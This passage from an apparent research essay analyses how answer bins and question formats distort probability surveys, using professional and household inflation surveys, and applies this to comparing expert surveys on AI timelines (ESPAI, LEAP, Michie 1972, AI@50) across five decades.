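The evidence is against other explanations for the drop in uncertainty at that moment. The survey also collects probabilities for two measures of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, and their bins did not change. A statistical search for breaks at unknown dates found one in GDP-deflator uncertainty in the first quarter of 2014, for forecasts of both the current and the next year, but none near 2014 for either core measure. Actual GDP-deflator inflation did not become less volatile around then either. Knüppel and Pavlova also tested directly for a change in core uncertainty between 2010–2013 and 2014–2019 and found an average change of about 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.74).

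The information lost in wide bins could explain part of the fall in measured uncertainty, but it doesn't appear to be the main cause. If a forecaster is sure that inflation will be between 1.8 and 2 percent, the fitted triangle is one point wide on the old form, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and half a point wide on the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If this were the main cause of the fall, merging the narrow bins back into wide ones would restore the old level of uncertainty. Lahiri and Wang, whose work Knüppel and Pavlova cite, found that merging bins has only minor effects in this survey.

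Forecasters also used fewer of the new bins than they would have needed to report an unchanged belief. Glas and Hartmann found that the average number of bins used rose from four to five, but reporting the same belief would have taken about eight. The range a typical answer covered therefore shrank from about 4 points to 2.5.

### Measuring the effect of bin width

Knüppel and Pavlova summarise the effect with a single number, g:

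σ = c × xᵍ

Here σ is the measured standard deviation, x is the bin width in percentage points, and c depends on the forecast horizon. If g is 0, the width has no effect, as most studies of the survey assume. If g is 1, σ is proportional to the width. This would happen if forecasters always gave, say, 20%, 65% and 15% to three neighbouring bins, whatever their width.

The formula is linear in logarithms, so g is the average fall in ln σ divided by ln 2. For 2010 to 2019, g is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.03, many standard errors from both 0 and 1. Halving the bin width therefore multiplies measured uncertainty by 0.5^0.56 = 0.68.

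They chose 2010 to 2019 because core uncertainty showed the least sign of change in those years. That choice could favour the assumption they needed, but g stays between 0.47 and 0.58 across all 19 sample periods they report. The average of 0.56 could also hide two groups, one reporting its beliefs accurately and one ignoring bin widths, so they estimated g separately for each of the 46 forecasters who had answered both before and after the change. The distribution of these estimates had a single peak and a mean of 0.64, so most forecasters appear to adjust partly to the new widths.

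The estimate's weakness is that it comes from one change in one variable and assumes that the number of bins has no effect of its own.

### Uncertainty since 1981, corrected

To remove the breaks, Knüppel and Pavlova convert every measurement to what one-point bins would have produced:

adjusted σ = measured σ × x⁻ᵍ

| Period | Width of the GDP-deflator bins | Multiply measured σ by | A measured 0.60 becomes |
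|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1991 | 2 points | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 1992 to 2013 | 1 point | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2014 to early 2025 | 0.5 points | 1.47 | 0.88 |

Changes in the bins alone would have made a group of forecasters with constant uncertainty seem less than half as uncertain in 2014 as in 1991. In the adjusted series, inflation uncertainty was at most slightly higher before 1992 than after, and it has been above average since 2020. The raw series falls steeply in 1992 and 2014, which looks like a long decline in uncertainty.

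The 2014 break necessarily disappears, because Knüppel and Pavlova used it to estimate g. They did not use the 1992 break, so it is a better test, and it also disappears, for both inflation and output growth. This is good evidence that g is roughly right for growth too, though actual uncertainty may also have fallen before 1992, when the economy had already become calmer.

For growth since 2020, the organisers have used bins of many widths at once, so x has no obvious value. Knüppel and Pavlova recalculate σ from each forecaster's probabilities as if the bins still had their old one-point widths. They then set x to the ratio of the real σ to this hypothetical one. If the real σ were 2.0 and the hypothetical one 0.8, x would be 2.5 and the adjusted σ would be 2.0 × 2.5^(−0.56), or about 1.2. After this correction, growth uncertainty still reached a record in the pandemic, but the jump was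 much smaller than in the raw data.

Other common fixes work less well. Some economists merge narrow bins into wide ones to make the periods match, which is valid only if forecasters report the same beliefs whatever the bin width. Others remove the average difference between periods, which also removes any real change in uncertainty.

The correction matters for claims about overconfidence, because halving the bin width multiplies the stated variance by 0.68², or 0.46. Forecasters who looked calibrated with one-point bins would look overconfident by a factor of 2.2 in variance with half-point bins, even if their beliefs and errors stayed the same. Bassetti and colleagues' inflation estimates combine answers from all three bin widths, so part of the overconfidence they found may come from the survey's bins.

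Knüppel and Pavlova work out which bin widths would make forecasters' reported uncertainty look right on average. For inflation forecasts made early in one year for the next, past errors and disagreement imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, whereas one-point bins produce about 0.8. Doubling the bin width multiplies the 0.8 by 1.47, which brings it to about 1.2. They recommend bins of 2 points for inflation and 2.5 for growth at that horizon, shrinking to 1 point by the end of the target year. These widths are sensible if the aim is a correct average, but a correct average would not show that forecasters know how uncertain they are. Even with these widths, the recalculated uncertainty hardly changes with forecasters' actual errors.

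### Shifted and stretched scales for households

Households are far more sensitive to the scale. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) gave each of 13 versions of the same question to about 100 Americans in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%. The baseline was the New York Fed's scale, which has ten bins, including open bins below −12% and above 12%. Other versions shifted this scale up or down, stretched it or squeezed it.

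Shifting the scale changed people's forecasts. The average probability of deflation (falling prices) was 9% on the baseline scale, 36% when the scale's centre was −12%, and 3% when it was +12%. The average of people's mean forecasts ranged from −0.3% to 8.2% across the scales. These means depend partly on assumptions about the open-ended bins, but the probabilities of deflation do not, because zero was a bin limit on every form.

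Stretching the scale had an even more regular effect. The last column below applies the formula for g to the reported averages.

| Width of all the bins, relative to the baseline | Average standard deviation (points) | Implied g, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| One half | 1.84 | 0.74 |
| Baseline | 3.08 | |
| Double | 6.08 | 0.98 |

When the bins were twice as wide, respondents almost entirely ignored the width. They used about six bins on average in every version of the scale. Narrowing the bins also moved the average forecast towards zero, the centre of the scale, from 5.6% with the baseline bins to 2.6% with quarter-width bins.

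Respondents gave a range more probability when it was split into more bins, as Fox and Clemen would predict. They put 13% between −2% and 2% when that range had two bins, as in the baseline, 17% when it had four, and 20% when it had six. An official who saw only the six-bin version might conclude that more people expected stable prices.

After giving probabilities, each person also gave a single-figure forecast, which varied much less across the scales. Neither the size of that figure nor the share of people expecting prices to rise differed significantly from the baseline on any shifted scale. In each shifted group, 93 to 95 of nearly 100 people said that prices would rise, including the group that had just put a 36% probability on deflation. For AI surveys, this suggests that a date people write in may be less vulnerable than probabilities over printed ranges. It doesn't show that surveys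 in which people tick a range are safe, because Schwarz and colleagues found their effect in that format.

The results were similar in Germany, where the Bundesbank included two of the altered scales in its household survey of June 2022. Among 4,094 households, moving the scale up by 4 points cut the probability they assigned to deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%. Splitting the central bins raised the probability they assigned to inflation between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%, about the same proportional increase as in the United States. Becker and colleagues found little evidence that education, financial literacy or knowledge of the central bank's target made people less sensitive to the choice of bins.

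They consider two explanations. People may use shortcuts, such as favouring the middle of a scale or giving some probability to each bin, and the steadiness of the later answers supports this. Or people may reasonably infer that the surveyors put the likeliest values in the middle. Moving the scale down by 12 points lowered the average forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up by 12 raised it by only 2.6. If people were simply drawn to the middle, the two shifts should have had about equal effects, whereas someone who already expects high inflation may discount a scale that seems to imply deflation.

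Reported changes over time can be unreliable even when the scale stays fixed. Suppose reported forecasts always land three quarters of the way from the centre of the scale to the person's real belief. On a scale centred at 4%, if the belief rises from 2% to 6%, the reported forecast rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, or 3 points instead of 4. Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026), in *Measuring inflation expectations*, the journal version of the study, warn that the scales can also create spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

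One remedy is to fit the scale to the respondent. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, report that moving the scale closer to households' current expectations improved the quality of their answers in two large randomised experiments. When an organiser has to change a scale, running the old and new versions side by side for a while would let analysts link the two series.

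### Fixed years and fixed probabilities in ESPAI

ESPAI randomly split respondents between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, so its data can be used to compare formats but not bins. The table gives the 2023 answers that Adamczewski published, before any curve fitting. Each cell shows the median answer, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
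|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities:** years until 10% likely | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| **Fixed years:** probability within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

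For HLMI, the typical respondent in the fixed-probabilities group, who named years, put the 50% point 20 years away. The typical respondent in the fixed-years group, who gave probabilities, answered 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Linear interpolation between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40 years, compared with 10% and 50% from the fixed-years group. The fixed-probabilities figures are higher by about 13 percentage points at 10 years, 20 at 20 years and 27 at 40 years.

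The formats also disagree on FAOL. Straight lines through the fixed-probabilities medians give about 23% at 50 years, while the fixed-years group said 10%. But the two milestones differ more than the two formats do. Within 20 years, the fixed-years medians are 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The two fixed-years forms ended at 40 and 50 years, but this cannot be the main reason for the gap between milestones, because the gap is just as visible in the fixed-probabilities answers, where the forms listed the same three probabilities.

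Nearer and narrower milestones show the same pattern. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. When fixed-probabilities respondents were asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier, and most gave a considerably earlier year.

Partition dependence probably does not explain the gap between the formats. The three dates in the fixed-years question divide the future into four periods, and an equal split over those would give 25%, 50% and 75% at the three dates. The fixed-years medians are all lower, so any drift towards an equal split would have raised them, making the fixed-years forecasts earlier and narrowing the gap. Asking when something will be 90% likely may instead lead people to assume that it will happen and look for a date that fits. On the fixed-years form, someone who doubts that it will ever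 happen can express this by giving small probabilities. Nobody has tested either explanation on AI researchers.

### Which format is more accurate

No survey has settled which of the two formats gives better forecasts of AI, and Adamczewski combines them. The general evidence slightly favours fixed values. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared asking for probabilities at fixed values with asking for values at fixed probabilities. Fixing the values, as ESPAI's fixed-years format does, gave slightly but consistently better results for accuracy, precision and logical order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

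Other researchers have found that forecasts given as quantiles are more reliable than those given as probabilities over ranges, so which format does better may depend on the task and the measure of quality. Neither result transfers easily to AI timelines, because researchers in such experiments know the right answer or soon learn it, whereas the last date on an HLMI form is 40 years away.

The 2016 ESPAI offers a partial test, because its fixed-years respondents gave probabilities for many narrower milestones within 10 years, by 2026, and those forecasts can now be scored against what happened. To score the fixed-probabilities respondents at the same date, an analyst would first have to fit a curve to each person's three dates, so the comparison would partly test the curve. A good record on narrow tasks would also be only indirect evidence about HLMI. The formats may not differ much over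 such short periods. In an informal comparison of ten of the 2016 milestones, the fixed-years answers implied a later arrival than the fixed-probabilities answers for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two.

### Three scenarios as the only categories

Bins can be descriptions rather than numbers. In the first LEAP survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute offered only three categories, which described possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and were called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

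A critic objected that even the slow scenario described very fast progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and could write a short song that listeners would rate as highly as a major record label's release. Some household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no separate category, and the word "slow" may have led respondents to think this was the least a reasonable person could expect.

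One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the range, so a forecaster who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it. On this reading, the slow scenario works like an open-ended bin. The author added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that more categories would have made a long survey longer. The reply addresses the complaint about missing outcomes, but not the complaint that the options influence the answers. If people take the middle option as normal, moving all three descriptions up would raise their forecasts, much as a higher inflation scale did for households. The average answers were 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. They could reflect the panel's real expectations, an attraction to the middle, or both, and we cannot tell which from a single set of scenarios.

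There was a further dispute over what the percentages meant. The institute first published them as probabilities, for example a 23% chance of rapid progress. But panellists had predicted shares of a future vote. Write P(w) for the probability a forecaster gives to each possible state of the world, w. If they report the share they expect on average, then

predicted share for a scenario = sum over all w of P(w) × share of the panel choosing that scenario in w

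The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario equals that scenario's probability only if the whole panel would agree however AI develops. Suppose a forecaster is certain how AI will develop, and certain that the panel will split 30%, 50% and 20% over how to describe it. The forecaster would report 30%, 50% and 20%, and a reader would mistake a predicted disagreement for uncertainty about AI. A report can also hide real uncertainty. Someone who gives a 51% chance to unmistakably rapid progress and 49% to almost none might report 100% for rapid, if they think the question asks for the most likely result of the vote.

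The author initially defended calling the figures probabilities, as long as the report added the words "best matching". By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers accurately, but they still aren't probabilities, because nobody asked how sure each panellist was.

### From inflation bins to AI dates

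The effects probably run in the same direction for forecasts of AI dates. Professional forecasters, households and decision analysts have all changed their answers depending on the bins they were offered, and knowing the subject reduced the bias without removing it. AI researchers know their field, but they get little feedback on forecasts of events decades away, so there is no reason to think they resist the effect better than economists who see the outcome within two years.

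The size of the effect, 0.56, does not carry over to AI surveys. It comes from equal bins for a quantity that forecasters track every quarter, whereas AI surveys usually have a few bins of very different widths, the last with no upper limit. Stretching "20 to 50 years" to "20 to 100" would change both the width of one bin and the start of another, and no single x in the formula can represent that change. In surveys where each person ticks one box, there is no individual standard deviation to correct. No AI survey has an equivalent of the core-inflation questions, which stayed the same while the other bins changed and showed that beliefs had not moved.

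Small probabilities may be especially sensitive to the answer options, and AI surveys collect many of them for early dates. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" next to examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The second format changed the unit and added examples, so the 750,000-fold gap doesn't show what changing the bins alone would do. But it makes it hard to know how literally to read a median answer of 0% or 2% for full automation.

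AI Impacts could test this directly with little extra effort by giving half of its fixed-years respondents the periods 10, 20 and 40 years and the other half 20, 40 and 80, then comparing the average probabilities at 20 and 40 years. In 2023, about 850 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-years format. If their probabilities had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, this split would probably reveal any difference of seven points or more.

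## Comparing AI surveys across five decades

The median forecasts from Michie's 1972 poll and the 2006 AI@50 poll may be far apart, although they look almost equal in the table kept by AI Impacts, which lists them as "Median 50y (2022)" and "median >50y (2056)". The 50 in the 1972 entry is the label of an answer that may also have covered much shorter periods, while the 50 in the 2006 entry is the lower limit of an open-ended bin. The median respondent may have expected human-level AI in 25 years in 1972 and in 250 years in 2006.

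### Two readings of Michie's labels

Michie's graph has points at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) uses the table that Firschein and colleagues published and treats the labels as upper bounds. Under this interpretation, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). The median is then between 20 and 50 years, and linear interpolation puts it at about 42 years, or 2014.

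If respondents instead picked the nearest value, "20" covers 15 to 35 years and "50" covers 35 to 50, so the median lies between 35 and 50 years. The upper limit could be slightly higher if people who expected 55 years also chose "50". Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, raised the similar possibility that some respondents would have said 35 years and "rounded up to fifty".

AI Impacts mixes the two readings in one sentence, which treats "20" as a ceiling ("by 1992") but "50" as an estimate of 2022.

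How the answer "50" is read affects several published conclusions. Grace noted that the 1972 median was 50 years away, further than in almost all later surveys, whose medians were 30 to 40 years away. But if "50" covers 20 to 50 years, or 35 to 50, the 1972 median could equally be 38. Grace also observed in January 2015 that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been disproved, counting everyone who chose "50" or "more than 50". But anyone who chose "50" and meant 25 years was already wrong in 1997, so the claim is certain only for the roughly 41% who chose "more than 50".

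Another of Grace's conclusions holds under both codings. At most 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, so this group was not making the familiar forecast that AI is 20 years away.

The four or five people who apparently gave no date can't change which bin contains the median. By either count of the graph, 37 of the 67 computer scientists chose 50 years or less. That is 55% of the group, even if everyone who gave no date is counted as expecting AI later or never.

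### AI@50 with and without "never"

The 2006 median falls in the open-ended bin whether or not the 50 "never" answers are counted, so it is after 2056, but the survey gives no upper limit.

The shares depend on how "never" answers are treated. Of all participants, 19% expected success within 50 years, compared with 32% of those who chose a period. The 19% figure compares better with Michie's results, because any 1972 respondents who thought human-level AI was impossible probably ticked "more than 50" or left the question blank. Using both figures shows whether a conclusion depends on that assumption about the 1972 respondents.

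### Recoding the surveys to 20 and 50 years

Comparing the surveys requires a quantity that can be calculated from all of them. For a survey that asked for one date, this can be the share of respondents whose date falls within a given period. For a survey that asked for probabilities, it can be the share who considered the event at least 50% likely within that period. These shares are comparable if people who gave a single date gave their median.

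The table applies this to periods of 20 and 50 years. Where a survey team published only a median, we know only whether the share is below or above half. The ESPAI rows use the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the raw answers published by Adamczewski.

| Survey | Median, years away | Median, calendar year | Share within 20 years | Share within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie, labels as ceilings | 20–50 | 1992–2022 | 27% | 59% |
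| 1972, Michie, labels as nearest values | 35–50 | 2007–2022 | 2–27% | 59% |
| 2005, Bainbridge | 80 | 2085 | Below half | Below half |
| 2006, AI@50, all answers | Over 50 | After 2056 | 5–7% | 19% |
| 2006, AI@50, without "never" | Over 50 | After 2056 | 8–12% | 32% |
| 2007, Klein | 23–43 | 2030–2050 | Below half | Above half |
| 2009, AGI-09 | 31 | 2040 | Below half | Above half |
| 2011, Future of Humanity Institute | 39 | 2050 | Below half | Above half |
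| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 27 | 2040 | Below half | Above half |
| 2017, Walsh, AI researchers | 33–58 | 2050–2075 | Below half | Unknown |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 56 | 2074 | Below half | Below half |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 2059 | Below half | Above half |
| 2023, ESPAI, HLMI, fixed probabilities | 20 | 2043 | At least half | At least 85% |
| 2023, ESPAI, HLMI, fixed years | 20–40 | 2043–2063 | 15–50% | At least half |
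| 2023, ESPAI, FAOL, fixed probabilities | 70 | 2093 | 15–50% | 15–50% |
| 2023, ESPAI, FAOL, fixed years | Over 50 | After 2073 | At most 15% | 15–50% |
| 2026, LEAP experts | About 24–39 | About 2050–2065 | Below half | Above half |

Walsh's published median of 2061 is interpolated between two dates on the survey form, 2050 and 2075. The year 2067, 50 years after the survey, falls between the same two dates, so we can't tell from the published median whether more or less than half of the forecasts fall within 50 years.

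The probabilities people gave for these periods are no easier to compare. In the surveys of 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, the medians imply that a typical respondent gave between 10% and 50% for the first 20 years and between 50% and 90% for the first 50. These ranges are too wide to rank the three surveys. The 2026 LEAP medians imply 20% to 40% within 20 years and 60% to 80% within 50, which fall inside the same ranges.

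Some differences between surveys are larger than the bounds. The share of respondents expecting human-level AI within 50 years was 59% in Michie's 1972 poll and 19% or 32% in the 2006 AI@50 poll. The gap remains after allowing for sampling error, since the 95% interval is 47% to 71% for Michie's poll and 21% to 42% for AI@50, even using the higher figure. The AI@50 median is also clearly later than the medians in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13.

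Other differences are not robust. At 20 years, the 1972 share exceeds the 2006 share if Michie's labels were ceilings, but could be smaller if they were nearest values. The comparison between 1972 and 2023 depends on which ESPAI question the analyst uses. For HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format, at least 85% of AI researchers in 2023 put the 50% date within 50 years, so they expected success much sooner than Michie's respondents. For FAOL, fewer than half did, so they expected it later.

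### Years away and calendar years

A forecast's calendar date can stay the same between surveys while the number of years until that date falls. Participants at the 2009 AGI conference and at the two linked AGI conferences of 2012 gave the same median date for a 50% chance, 2040, which was 31 years away in 2009 and 28 in 2012. Between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI, the HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the time from survey to forecast date fell from 45 years to 38.

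The distance matters for a common complaint about AI forecasts. Müller and Bostrom mention in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever one asks. This sounds like a failure to learn, but a person who never changes their mind can produce the same pattern. Suppose that someone in 1972 held the lognormal distribution from the running example, with a median of 37 years. By 2006 they have learned only that human-level AI has not arrived in the first 34 years. Their new median is the date m, counted from 1972, at which

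F(m) = F(34) + (1 − F(34))/2

F(34) is 0.47, so F(m) must be 0.73, which gives m = 72 years. In 2006 the median forecast is therefore 38 years away, one year further than in 1972, and its date has moved from 2009 to 2044. The long tail causes this because a forecaster who allows for very late dates has to move probability onto them as the early ones pass.

The calculation also gives a baseline for the 2006 poll. If Michie's labels are read as ceilings, 27% of his respondents expected success within 20 years and 59% within 50, almost the same as the 28% and 61% on this lognormal curve. If the 2006 participants had held the same beliefs, updated only for the passage of time, about 59% would have expected success within 50 years. The actual figure was 19% or 32%, so the passage of time can't explain the difference.

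### One distribution through three answer formats

An analyst can isolate the effect of the answer formats by keeping beliefs fixed. The table below applies the formats of 1972, 2006 and 2023 to the same lognormal, which has a median of 37 years. For the two older formats, each person has one date in mind, and the dates across people follow the lognormal. For the 2023 formats, every person holds the lognormal as their own distribution. The pooled curve is therefore the same in every row. For 2023, the calculation fits a gamma curve to the three answers by squared error, as Grace and colleagues did.

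| Format | Reported median (years) | Apparently within 20 years | Apparently within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 37 | 28% | 61% |
| 1972, people tick the next label up | 50 | 28% | 61% |
| 1972, people tick the nearest label | 50 | 48% | 61% |
| 2006, bins of AI@50 | "26 to 50" | 11% to 35% | 61% |
| 2023, years for 10%, 50%, 90% | 40 | 27% | 59% |
| 2023, probabilities for 10, 20, 40 years | 37 | 26% | 63% |

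The reported median ranges from 37 to 50 years although nobody's beliefs differ. The 2006 row could produce an even larger difference, depending on which limit of the bin an analyst quotes. The upper limit, used in the table entry for Michie, gives 50 years (2056), while the lower limit, used in the entry for AI@50, gives 26 years (2032).

In the 1972 format, how respondents read the labels matters most at 20 years. If they tick the nearest label, those who expect the milestone in 21 to 35 years choose "20". An analyst who treats each label as an upper limit would then put the share expecting the milestone within 20 years at 48% instead of 28%.

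The share within 50 years looks stable, with a range of four points, because all the older forms have a limit at 50. But that result depends on whether the variation is between respondents or within each respondent's own distribution. If every respondent in 1972 and 2006 had held the lognormal as their own distribution and ticked the answer containing their median, all of them would have chosen "50" or "26 to 50". The surveys would then have shown 0% within 20 years and 100% within 50, compared with about 27% and 60% in 2023.

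In the 2023 rows, recording and curve fitting make ESPAI's fixed-probabilities median about three years later than its fixed-years median. But real respondents who received fixed probabilities gave a 50% date 17 years earlier than those who received fixed years. The loss of information therefore can't explain the gap between the formats, which must come from how people answer the two questions. The table leaves out such effects, so it understates how much a change of format can matter.

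### Why a model can't separate opinion from format

Analysts often deal with differences between surveys by adding a term for each one to a statistical model:

recorded median = opinion in that year + effect of the format

This works when the same format appears in several years, or several formats appear in the same year. If every year has its own format, the model has one recorded number for each year and two unknowns to explain it. For example, the recorded forecast is 50 years for 1972, and the combined 2023 ESPAI answers give 24 years for HLMI. One explanation is that opinion shifted by 26 years and the formats had no effect. Another is that opinion stayed at 37 years, the 1972 format added 13 and the 2023 format subtracted 13. Both fit the data perfectly, and so does any combination in between. More respondents would make the two recorded numbers more precise but wouldn't help choose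 between the explanations.

An analyst can estimate the change in opinion by adding an assumption, but the assumption then largely determines the estimate. Suppose they treat the 17-year gap between ESPAI's formats as the standard deviation of the difference between any two formats. The estimated change since 1972 is then a fall of 26 years, with a 95% interval from a fall of 59 years to a rise of 7. They could narrow the interval by assuming that format effects average out to zero over time, but the formats also have a trend. Surveys before 2009 mostly collected one date or bin per person, and most later ones collected probabilities, so a steady effect of that switch would look exactly like a steady change of opinion.

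The problem exists even for a single forecaster. Muehlhauser collected four statements by the mathematician I. J. Good about machines that surpass human intelligence or something close to it:

- In 1959, Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that it came within a century. This gives a range of about 1972 to 1989.
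- In 1962, Good named a single year, 1978.
- In 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century.
- In 1970, Good's estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser concludes that Good had moved the date later by 1970. The 1962 estimate of 1978 supports this, because it falls before the start of the 1970 range. But the 1959 and 1970 ranges overlap. The 1965 statement gives only an upper limit on Good's median, which is consistent with both 1978 and 1994, so we can't tell whether Good changed position before or after making it.

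### ESPAI in 2022 and 2023

Random assignment solves the problem for ESPAI because both formats appear in every round. An analyst can compare answers to the same question in the same format across years, so the effect of the format cancels out.

Grace and colleagues found that the combined 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL between 2022 and 2023. They then tested the change using only respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, with a test that limits the influence of extreme answers, and it was significant for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). For HLMI, even the later of the two formats' 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

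The comparison would have failed if AI Impacts had used only one format in each survey and switched formats between surveys. Switching from fixed years to fixed probabilities would have brought the HLMI date about 17 years closer even if no one's opinion had changed, which is more than the 13 years that researchers' answers actually moved. A smaller change in the mix, such as a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of people answering in fixed years, would have moved the combined date by only about two years.

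The size of the FAOL shift is less certain than its direction. Even in the 2023 survey, the 50% date is 93 years away, but the fixed-years form stops at 50 years. For the half of the sample given that form, the contribution to the 50% date therefore comes mostly from the tails of fitted gamma curves. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date also moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. The dates for two such similar events should not move in opposite directions if they closely track one underlying opinion.

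Forecasts for narrower milestones moved much less than those for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks worded identically in 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates moved an average of one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these dates were less than a decade away, so they had less room to move, and the small shift doesn't contradict the larger one for HLMI. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of that is automatic, because the forecast date of an unmet milestone gets later as the early years pass, as the 1972 median did in the lognormal example.

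One objection to subtracting the effect of the format is that it assumes an underlying opinion exists. Adamczewski notes that some people might describe expert opinion on these questions as undefined or unstable, since it varies so much with the wording. If so, randomisation cannot show when AI researchers "really" expect HLMI, but it can still show that they answered the same question differently a year later, which is what a comparison over time requires.

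### The question that LEAP repeated

LEAP goes further by asking the same people the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panellists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", level 8 a "technology of the century" and level 9 a "technology of the millennium". The wording and the bins stayed the same, so neither can explain a change in the answers.

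Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Across both groups, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level and 74% changed it by one level or less. With a new sample each time, researchers would have had to detect this small net shift among much larger differences between people.

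Even with an unchanged question, the choice of summary affects how large the shift looks. The share of experts who gave the most probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, which seems like a much bigger change than a shift of 0.2 of a level in the average. But a person's most likely bin can change after a tiny adjustment, such as from 33% on level 7 and 32% on level 8 to the reverse. The average uses all of a person's probabilities, so it is the safer guide to how far beliefs moved.

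The institute's question about the date of AGI has no earlier round, so it can't yet show a trend. Comparing it with ESPAI would be misleading, because the LEAP date depends on a vote of the panel, which may recognise AGI some time after it exists. The LEAP medians for the 50% date are after 2050, against 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI, which could make it look as if expectations moved later during three years of rapid progress in AI. If the institute repeats the question unchanged, comparing the two rounds will be more useful than any comparison with an older survey.

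### Milestones, samples and response rates

Even if an analyst could remove every effect of the answer format, the older surveys would still cover different events. AI@50 shows how much that matters, because its organisers asked the same audience several questions on the same day. Müller and Bostrom report the share of participants who expected each milestone within 50 years: 19% for machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence, 46% for understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and 49% for understanding its basic mental steps well enough to do so. The choice of milestone therefore changed the share by 27 to 30 points, while the drop from 1972 to 2006 was 27 to 40 points. That drop is the clearest change that remains after accounting for the bounds, but most of it could come from Michie asking about "intelligence at adult human level" and AI@50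 about "every other aspect of human intelligence".

The choice of respondents also affects the results. On identical forms, the medians of Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed by up to ten years, and those of Walsh's AI researchers and news readers differed by 22 years.

Low response rates could also skew the results. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people with unusual views were more likely to reply and found none that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of their respondents reported having thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. The 1972 poll can't be checked this way because Michie's article doesn't state how many computer scientists received the questions or how they were chosen.
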